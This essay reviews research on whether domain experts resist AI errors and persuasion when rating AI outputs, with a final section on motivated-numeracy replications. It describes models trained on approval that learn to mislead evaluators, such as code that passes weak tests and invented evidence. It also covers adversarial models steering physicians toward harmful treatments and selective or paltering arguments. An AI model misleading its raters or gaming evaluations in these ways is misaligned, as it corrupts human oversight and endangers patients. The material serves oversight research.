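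In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They looked at photographs of many different skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI's advice was correct about 79% of the time. Correct advice helped the physicians a great deal, and wrong advice had no measurable effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Written explanations produced the smallest improvement of the four formats, although the difference from the bare verdict was not statistically significant.

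According to Columbia DBMI, lead author Orson Xu says that experts can test an AI's explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. The physicians' confidence supports this. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, as one would expect if they were checking the explanations against their own knowledge.

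However, the physicians' resistance may be weaker than it looks. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Accuracy also doesn't measure how often they accepted the AI's mistakes. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI scores zero both times, but an evaluator who did this would have approved a wrong answer.

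Physicians also often declined to follow the AI when it was right. With its help, their first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time. Even if all of those correct answers came from following the AI, physicians put its correct diagnosis first in only about four in ten of the cases where it was right. They were more willing to list it as a possibility, and the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among their three rose from 16% to about 60%. Some of their resistance may therefore have come from a strict threshold for accepting AI advice rather than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

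The public and the physicians did different tasks, so comparing them directly could confuse the effect of expertise with that of task difficulty. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The share of "deferential" participants, who were right only on cases where the AI was right, was also an estimated 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

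That count exaggerates deference on a task this hard. Each participant saw two or three cases on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss both of two such cases 78% of the time, and could be counted as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would be counted as deferential more often for the same reason. The students also relied on the AI more when it was right, which suggests that some of the difference was real, but how much is uncertain.

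### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in each experiment made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's answer with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the AI's answer hidden. If physicians resist errors by checking advice against a diagnosis they already have in mind, they should resist fewer errors when they see the advice first.

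Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first, the largest increase for any type of explanation. Among the public, the average increase was 8.4 points and was not statistically significant. But the 153 physicians were split among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to about four people. Overall accuracy after the second look was also about the same in either order.

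If the effect is real, it matters for raters because most rating tasks show them the finished output straight away. A doctor who scores an AI treatment plan usually hasn't written their own plan first, and that is the situation in which the physicians seemed most deferential.

### Radiologists with more and less experience

Comparing doctors with the public shows what medical training does, but we have to compare doctors with each other to see how much protection comes from further years of practice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also included a group of radiologists with moderate experience in its mammogram experiment. The table shows how often each group chose the correct rating.

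| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The difference was nearly 40% smaller for very experienced radiologists than for inexperienced ones, but about the same for moderately experienced radiologists as for inexperienced ones. When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups did about equally well. A developer who tested these radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore have concluded that experience had little benefit.

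Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They may have trusted the system more because they first practised on ten mammograms for which every suggestion was correct. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, points out that the researchers did not compare these results with readings without AI. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, part of the difference in accuracy would have appeared even without AI.

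A more recent pilot study from the University of Nottingham made that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool.

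The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. For healthy patients whose images it had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). A radiologist can examine a marked area and dismiss it, but has no prompt to look again when the tool misses a cancer. Expertise may therefore protect raters better from false statements than from omissions. A pharmacist would probably notice a wrong dose in an AI answer, but might not notice that the answer omits a dangerous drug interaction. Ten readers are too few to settle this, and the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening.

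Advice can even harm the performance of skilled readers more than that of weaker ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older kind of computer aid for mammography. The aid raised cancer detection by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. Skilled readers have more correct detections to lose, because a radiologist who would have missed a tumour anyway can't be talked out of finding it, so the result contradicts the protective view less directly than it seems to. Even after a fall of that size, the best readers might still have found more cancers than the weakest. The size of the fall doesn't show how many errors each person lets through in the end, which is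 what matters to a developer.

Studies in other specialties are divided. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. On average, though, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own earlier one. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that explanations improved dermatologists' accuracy compared with AI predictions alone, but among 61 of them the improvement did not correlate with self-reported experience. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) also found that studies disagree on whether domain experts show automation bias at all.

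Some of this disagreement probably comes from what the studies measure. An average gain over all cases, like the one in the dermatologist study, combines the effects of right and wrong advice. Experienced doctors may gain less than inexperienced ones from right advice because they need it less, and lose less from wrong advice because they catch more of it. These two differences can cancel out in the average.

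### Why the protection is partial

Knowledge helps evaluators catch errors only if they use it to check the answer, which takes effort. The pathologists relied on the AI more when they were short of time, and their errors after wrong advice became larger, though not more frequent. Those who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more. Developers should therefore be wary of treating a rater's confidence as proof that they checked the answer.

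Reminding experts that a machine produced the advice may not help much either. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. This suggests that the clinicians failed to notice mistakes in advice of any kind, rather than placing special trust in machines.

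The protection is also limited to the expert's own field, as the judges' opinions on climate change illustrate. Many AI outputs span several fields. A business plan for a clinic might include medical claims, a tax calculation and an interpretation of employment law, and a physician who rates it is an expert only on the medical claims.

Finally, the evaluator must know something that the model does not. HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reports a study by Anriot and colleagues that compared AI systems with doctors on images of skin lesions. A modern AI model did better than doctors with less than three years' experience, but worse than experts with more than ten. The experts could presumably correct many of the model's errors, while the less experienced doctors would make the results worse if they overruled the model whenever they disagreed with it. As models improve, fewer people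 will know enough to catch the models' mistakes unaided.

The AI systems in these experiments gave fixed advice and did not answer objections. A physician who doubted a diagnosis could simply reject it, but doing so may be harder when a model is deliberately steering them towards a wrong diagnosis.

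## The view that expertise fails against a model that is trying to persuade

Researchers who expect expertise to fail against persuasion accept that experts catch more errors than novices in a random sample of wrong answers, but they think training will make the errors that evaluators see far from random. When a model mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma because of a gap in its training, the error has no particular connection to the person who reads it, and a dermatologist may find it obvious or hard to spot. A model that aims for approval, or for a particular wrong answer, can make whichever error the dermatologist is least likely to notice.

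### How selection erodes an expert's advantage

Suppose an expert accepts 5% of wrong arguments and a novice accepts 20%. A model that presents one wrong argument at random misleads the novice four times as often as the expert. Now give the model n wrong arguments to choose from, and assume that whether the evaluator would accept one of them is independent of whether they would accept the others. If the evaluator accepts a share p of wrong arguments, the chance that at least one of the n would work is

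1 − (1 − p)^n

| Wrong arguments to choose from | Chance that one works on the expert | Chance that one works on the novice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 19% | 59% |
| 16 | 56% | 97% |
| 64 | 96% | almost 100% |

The expert's knowledge still helps, since the model needs a little over four times as many arguments to have the same chance with the expert as with the novice. But this is not much of an obstacle, because language models need very little compute to produce arguments.

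The example assumes that the model can find the argument that works and show only that one. An expert who had already heard fifteen bad arguments would probably distrust the sixteenth. A model can't know in advance what an evaluator will accept, but reinforcement learning does much of the searching. The model gradually learns to produce the kinds of argument that evaluators accept, even if nobody knows why they work. This search is most effective against the people whose approval guides it. A model trained on novices' ratings will learn what novices accept, and an expert might reject much of that. The example also leaves out any reply to the argument. In a debate, an opposing system could point out the flaw, though a debater might also win by rhetoric.

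Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Experts often reject an argument because they know its conclusion is false, and they will then reject every other argument for the same conclusion. A hypothetical expert could accept any wrong argument on the 5% of questions where they have a gap in their knowledge, and none on the other 95%. This expert also accepts 5% of wrong arguments on average, but the model's chance of success on a given question stays at 5% however many arguments it has. Real experts presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A pharmacist who knows the right dose will reject every argument for a dose ten times as high, but may be unsure which of two similar drugs suits a patient with several illnesses. On that question, a better argument could succeed after others failed.

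Firm knowledge protects evaluators less if the model can also vary where it makes errors. A treatment plan several pages long could contain an error in many places, and training on evaluators' approval will favour errors in the parts they know least about.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the selection argument to a proposal to have AI systems research how to make later AI systems safe. Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge unreliably, such as deciding how much an experiment shows about a future model. If developers train research systems on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no system is pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those people make.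 That would make experts in particular less reliable, because the pattern recognition that seems to keep judges impartial comes from experience of human cases.

Training on expert approval may nevertheless produce a better model. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which an expert would catch 90 and a novice 60. If training replaces every error the evaluator catches with a correct answer, the expert's model still makes 10 errors and the novice's makes 40. Each evaluator would then approve all of their own model's remaining errors, so the expert's wrong-acceptance rate would rise from 10% to 100% even though the model had improved. The result is much worse if training instead replaces the caught errors with ones the evaluator misses.

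### What training on approval did to evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models that were small for the time. They ran an experiment with questions about long passages using two reward models, one of which was trained on the public's general preferences between chatbot answers. They also ran a separate experiment on programming. In all three versions, evaluators approved more wrong outputs after RLHF.

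| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, overall approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. Training had mostly made wrong answers more convincing. On the reading questions, the models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence more believable.

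The programming experiment is more relevant to experts. The evaluators were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with experience in Python, the language of the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. The programs had also become harder to read, which led evaluators to rely more on testing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

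In the programming experiment, however, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available instead of using human ratings, because they had noticed that evaluators wrote only a few simple tests. This reward imitated evaluators' verdicts fairly well, but it also targeted a known weakness in their testing. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled evaluators far less often. The experiment shows that experienced programmers are vulnerable, but it did not compare evaluators of different ability, so it doesn't show whether better programmers would be less vulnerable.

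### Physicians against an adversarial model

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of professionals. It involved 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. The physicians made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised neurocritical cases with help from an AI system.

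Each physician unknowingly used two versions of the same model. The aligned version steered them towards options that a consensus of experts judged correct, and the adversarial version towards options the experts judged harmful. The results cover 2,485 decision points.

| | Aligned version | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

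After statistical adjustment, the adversarial version raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with it, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

More clinical experience brought no clear protection. But every participant was a physician working in their own field, so the experiment covered a narrow range of expertise. The abstract reports no lay group for comparison. Laypeople might have followed the adversarial version even more often, since they would have had little else to go on. The physicians' expertise was not enough to protect them, but it may still have helped.

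The abstract also gives no results for physicians working without AI. The aligned version presumably led physicians to some of their correct answers, so the fall in correct answers from 83% to 25% combines the loss of good advice with the effect of bad advice. But the loss of good advice alone could explain the harmful decisions only if physicians working unaided chose a harmful option about half the time, which is hard to believe of specialists.

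Signal detection theory suggests that the physicians could tell good advice from harmful advice to some extent, but were very ready to accept either. If we count each decision that matched the AI's aim as an acceptance, they accepted good advice 83% of the time and harmful advice 49% of the time, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.98 and a response bias (c) of about −0.46. The calculation is approximate because some physicians would have chosen the correct option without any advice.

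Members of the public can also be steered this way. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers that covertly favoured worse options moved people's preferences towards those options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. The 38 points and the physicians' 47 come from different tasks and measures, so comparing them doesn't show that experts are easier to mislead.

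### Whether truth has an advantage

Expertise would be a stronger defence if false arguments were usually weaker than true ones, because a careful reader could then reject them on their merits. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

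In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. However, arguing for the truth produced large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

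Restricting the model made more difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its average effect in favour of the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them hardly changed. The drop was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. A later model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them. In these experiments, a developer could protect people more reliably by changing the model than by relying on them to spot falsehoods.

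The model could still mislead with accurate claims. It picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have made them harmless, which is known as paltering. An expert who checked such an answer claim by claim might find nothing wrong. Experts should be better than novices at noticing the missing context, because this takes domain knowledge. But the mammography readers missed cancers that their AI tool had failed to mark, which suggests that even professionals find omissions hard to notice.

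Costello and colleagues also found that people with more education moved slightly less than others, frequent users of AI moved less, and people who trusted AI moved more. These estimates combine movement towards a theory with movement away from it, so a person who moved little may have been good at spotting false arguments or may just have been stubborn.

### Why conversation is hard to resist

Unlike a system that gives fixed advice, a chatbot can answer objections and keep adding reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this kind of persuasion is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their results show that evaluators may face a more effective persuader than any human they are used to. However, the experts in these experiments did the persuading, so the results don't show whether experts are harder to persuade.

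The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. AI systems still moved the other person's opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied the responses it would have generated in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

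The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied was barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

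This volume is a problem for experts because checking takes time. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims. A cardiologist may know at once that some are false but would have to look up others. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures measure only how far the AI outdid humans, so they don't show how well knowledgeable people resisted the AI itself.

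Among people the researchers contacted again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline wouldn't help a developer, because a rater's judgment enters the training data long before the persuasion wears off.

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments can't measure how often people accept wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, which have correct answers. In one of its experiments, the last question for each of the 420 students was one they had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. A language model that argued for the wrong answer persuaded 42% of the students who had a conversation with it, whereas a one-line message stating the wrong answer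 persuaded 17%.

In all four experiments, participants also rated their own expertise. Those who reported more expertise gave more correct answers at first, but they were no harder to persuade afterwards. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The expertise result supports the pessimistic view less strongly than it might appear to, because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and students who rate their own knowledge of physics are very different from working physicists. The researchers also chose many of the questions based on how confident each participant was. Experts are sure of the right answer more often, so this selection may have hidden one way that expertise helps.

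Confidence did help people resist persuasion when their first answer was right. The researchers estimated that a model arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct answer, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference to people who started with the wrong answer. Knowledge may therefore protect evaluators when it makes them confident and correct, but even then the model often persuaded them.

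Seeing the model make mistakes helped people only when they knew that it had been wrong. In the experiment with 420 students, some learned the correct answer after every conversation. A model that had been wrong four times in a row then persuaded 21% of them on the last question, while one that had been right each time persuaded 67%. Among students who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 48% and 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Raters on difficult tasks usually don't learn the correct answers either, because developers hire them to judge answers that nobody can check quickly.

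### Honest errors and selected errors

The pessimistic view is weakest where it generalizes from these experiments to models in ordinary use. Barrit's, Costello's and Hackenburg's teams each gave a model a position to argue for. Of these teams, only Wen's showed that a model can become misleading as a side effect of training, and it used small models and evaluators with little time. None of these studies tested experts and novices against the same persuasive model, so it is unknown how much of their advantage experts keep against such a model.

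Experts can also be vulnerable to errors that no training process selected. In the trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI, researchers deliberately added clinically significant errors to some of ChatGPT's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, consulting ChatGPT was optional in each of the six invented cases, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so. Reading a wrong answer therefore probably did more harm than the average difference of nearly 12 points between the groups, because that average includes results from physicians who never saw the wrong advice and from cases where the advice was sound.

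Physicians did better with a system that was unreliable but did not try to persuade them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on six difficult decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI system had performed badly in complex cases like these. Physicians who received simple recommendations from it chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. The system did not argue for its recommendations, so physicians could reject a poor one without having to rebut an argument.

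In Barrit's study, an adversarial model often misled neurocritical care physicians, but wrong advice had no measurable effect on physicians' accuracy in the dermatology study. A difference between the two systems helps explain these results. Barrit's model pushed physicians toward harmful choices and could respond to what each one said, while the dermatology system's mistakes were unintentional and not adapted to its readers. The dermatology physicians' low accuracy without AI may also have hidden some of the harm from wrong advice.

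Selection could produce both results with the same expert. A researcher who tested the expert in the selection example on random wrong arguments would find that the expert accepted 5% of them, and would conclude that expertise protects against persuasion. Another researcher, whose model picked the most convincing of 64 wrong arguments each time, would find that the model misled the same expert in 96% of cases.

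## Does numeracy really amplify political bias?

The gun-ban experiment by Kahan and colleagues did much to popularize the idea that skilled reasoners are the most biased. People read a table of crime figures more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics, and this partisan gap was wider among more numerate people. Most later experiments have also found a partisan gap, but few have found that it grows with numeracy.

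Researchers use "motivated numeracy" for both findings, which makes them easy to confuse. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports reproducing the effect, although the gap in its experiment did not grow with numeracy. It also counts work by Khanna and Sood as a successful replication. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) notes that Khanna and Sood did not examine how numeracy affects the gap, and that their sample included no one with low numeracy. For expert evaluators, it matters whether the gap grows with skill, because a gap of constant size gives no reason to prefer less skilled people.

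### The dispute over sample size

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, reported an early failure to replicate the result. They asked 76 undergraduates at Brown University to interpret several sets of invented data, some on political topics such as gun control and affirmative action. Students did worse when the correct answer contradicted their views. Among those who saw only the data, the gap was 25 percentage points for the more numerate and 26 for the less numerate.

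Kahan objected in an email to Ballarini and Sloman that their sample differed from his in size and in its range of numeracy and ideology. The email is reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog. Brandt made the same criticism in more detail in *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a guest post on Kahan's website. Only 1% of the students were conservative, and few probably had very low numeracy. Each student answered several problems, which makes comparisons between problems more precise but doesn't make up for having few students to compare by numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that their sample, 55 students in the key analysis, might have been too small to detect the effect.

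A rough calculation shows how much sample size matters. Suppose N people divide equally into four groups, more or less numerate and with a welcome or unwelcome correct answer. Each person answers one question, and about half of them get it right. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two partisan gaps is then about

3.92 / √N

The margin of error is 53 percentage points with 55 people and 8 with 2,355. In Kahan's experiment, the gap was 20 points wider among the more numerate. A study of 55 people could easily miss a difference of that size, or find one in the opposite direction. This calculation is simpler than the models in these papers. The 20 points also came from comparing committed partisans with high and low numeracy scores, so the average difference across a whole population would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

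Kahan and Peters replied to the critics in a 2017 paper that reported their own replication of the experiment. According to Connor and colleagues, the replication had 1,596 participants from varied backgrounds and reproduced the original result. This is evidence that the result was not a fluke of one sample, but a successful replication by an independent team would be more convincing.

In a second part of Ballarini and Sloman's experiment, half of the students saw competing interpretations of the data before they answered. For the tables, one interpretation compared the correct ratios and two used tempting shortcuts. Among the more numerate, accuracy was 68% with these interpretations and 43% without them, and the partisan gap was 3 points instead of 25. The less numerate did worse with the interpretations (13% correct, compared with 28%). Their partisan gap was also smaller, but with so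 few correct answers there was little room for one. The samples are small, but the results suggest that numerate people can recognise the right method when they are shown it, even if they dislike its conclusion.

### A test with a representative sample

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to address the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original experiment, from AmeriSpeak, a panel that selects people by probability sampling instead of taking volunteers. One of the original authors confirmed to them that the panel was representative enough. They also registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose an analysis because it gave the result they wanted.

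Each participant was randomly assigned one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants first gave their position on it and then took a nine-question numeracy test. Finally, they read about an invented study that compared cities with and without a policy, and chose which conclusion its results supported. The table of results contained the same four numbers as the original, and the correct conclusion was varied at random.

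The table below shows the main estimates as changes in the chance of a correct answer. The numeracy figures are per unit of the numeracy measure in the researchers' model.

| Comparison | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer suits the person's politics, compared with when it doesn't | +9.3 |
| Higher numeracy, when the correct answer is welcome | +11.1 |
| Higher numeracy, when the correct answer is unwelcome | +11.0 |
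| Extra benefit of numeracy when the correct answer is welcome | +0.2 |

In this experiment, numeracy helped people almost equally with welcome and unwelcome answers. If it amplified bias, it would help much more with welcome ones, as it did in the original experiment. The extra benefit in this experiment was 0.2 points (P = 0.94), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 94% of the time. The researchers also found no sign of amplification among liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans.

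The result for gun control, the original topic, was the opposite of the original finding. People with below-median numeracy were 19.2 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 1.9 points for those above the median. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original. Neither the gun-control nor the taxation result was statistically significant, and with about 470 people per topic, the margin of error is roughly 18 points. The average over all five topics is therefore much better evidence than the result for any single topic.

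This is a strong answer to the objection that earlier replications used small or unrepresentative samples. It cannot explain why Kahan and Peters found the effect twice. Americans may have reasoned differently about guns in 2022 than they did a decade earlier, or the original result may have been partly luck. The study could also have missed a small effect, or one confined to the most committed partisans. But if numeracy reliably made people more partisan across contested topics, the effect should have shown up in this sample.

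### Other topics and other countries

Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier tests by other teams. One replicated the finding that numeracy widens the gap, six did not, and three had mixed results. The replication, by Nurse and Grant, concerned climate change. Connor and colleagues report that it had 504 Australian participants, so its estimate of the difference between gaps is probably also imprecise.

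In Connor's own experiment, 746 people, most of them British, judged either a skin cream or a strict immigration policy meant to reduce radicalisation, after about ten minutes of researching the topic online. Their political outlook affected how they read the immigration data, but numeracy did not significantly change this effect. The researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money. They calculated that the smaller sample could reliably detect only effects nearly twice as large as the partisan gap they found, measured by how much each improves the statistical model's predictions. A moderate effect of numeracy could therefore have gone undetected. The numeracy test was also fairly easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, which made it harder to tell very numerate people from moderately numerate ones.

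Stagnaro's team lists *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, among the mixed results. However, Maguire, Persson and colleagues, three of whom worked on the replication, write in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) that it failed to find evidence that numeracy increases the bias.

Maguire's team then ran a new experiment with 1,500 Americans in the week before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant interpreted one table about COVID-19. Some tables covered the politically divisive topics of lockdowns, face masks, vaccine side effects and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The researchers expected Republicans and Democrats to read these tables in line with their parties' views, but found no partisan gap on any of them, even among more numerate participants. More numerate people also weren't more accurate on these topics, although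 numeracy usually helps people read such tables correctly.

In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested British participants in two experiments with about 1,000 people each. The political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. In both experiments, about 80% of the answers from highly numerate people were correct, compared with about 43% from people with low numeracy. The first experiment directly tested whether numeracy widened the ideological gap and found no such effect. But this test used only the 323 people who scored especially high or low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, and about half of them saw the skin-cream table instead of the political one, so it was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

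The table compares the experiments for which these details are available. "Gap" means the partisan or ideological gap.

| Experiment | Participants | Political topic | Gap? | Wider among the more numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 76 American students | Several | Yes | No |
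| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Chung and colleagues | 3,050 Americans | Mask mandates | Yes | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five topics | Yes | No |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 974 and 1,004 Britons | Prayer rooms | Yes | No |

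A "no" in the last column means only that the researchers did not detect a wider gap. Several of the experiments could have missed one, so they should not all be given equal weight. The case against amplification rests mainly on Stagnaro's experiment, which had a large sample and a wide range of numeracy and political views. The smaller experiments are consistent with it but add less evidence.

### Making the right answer easier to see

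Gustafsson mainly wanted to find out whether people would give up a convenient misreading if the data were easier to understand. Each participant saw the same problem twice. In the first experiment, the second version came with written instructions that worked through the percentages. This raised overall accuracy but reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages in the table. The results below are for the prayer-room problem in that experiment.

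| Authoritarianism score | Correct answer | Accuracy with counts only | Accuracy with percentages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Welcome | 64% | 64% |
| High | Unwelcome | 31% | 62% |
| Low | Welcome | 66% | 87% |
| Low | Unwelcome | 47% | 74% |

The gap shrank from 33 points to 2 among people with high scores, and from 19 to 13 among those with low scores. Most of the high scorers seem to have accepted an unwelcome conclusion once they could see it without doing a calculation. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, which can't be ruled out because no group saw the original table twice without help.

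Simplifying the data does not always reduce bias. Gustafsson's team describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used easier numbers in similar tables. Accuracy improved, but the bias hardly changed and did not depend on numeracy. People still had to realise that they needed to compare proportions.

If the gap is largest when checking takes work, a developer has more reason to worry about a long statistical argument than about a plainly wrong figure. Numerate evaluators have an advantage with the long argument if they do the work, but Gustafsson's results suggest that political content may discourage them from doing it. In the first experiment, highly numerate people were right 89% of the time about the skin cream and 68% of the time about prayer rooms, while people with low numeracy did about equally badly on both. In the second experiment, the drop was smaller, from 85% to 75%.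 Political content therefore reduced the advantage of highly numerate people, but it did not make them more one-sided than everyone else.

### Paying people to be right

If people misread unwelcome data because accuracy doesn't matter to them, paying them for correct answers should reduce their errors. Chung and colleagues review experiments by Bullock, Prior and their co-authors in which paying participants for correct answers or asking them to be accurate reduced partisan bias when they recalled facts and interpreted written information. This suggests that ordinary surveys exaggerate how biased people's beliefs are, because some participants answer carelessly or give answers they know are wrong.

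Khanna and Sood told people about a reward only after they had seen the numbers, to test whether partisans had understood unwelcome data but refused to admit it. An offer made beforehand can also change how carefully people read the data. The reward reduced the partisan gap among some groups but not others.

In May 2021, Chung's team gave 3,050 participants data on whether mask mandates raised or lowered COVID-19 cases, and told 2,034 of them beforehand that a correct answer would earn $1. Among the other 1,016, accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points for each standard deviation in how well the data fitted a person's politics. The researchers predicted that this effect would grow with numeracy and that money would slow its growth. But Stagnaro's team counts the study among those that did not find such growth, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether money could prevent that growth.

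Experimenters can pay for correct answers because they wrote the problems and know the solutions. A developer who hires experts to judge outputs that nobody else can check cannot do the same, because the developer does not know which judgments are correct.

### Motives and prior beliefs

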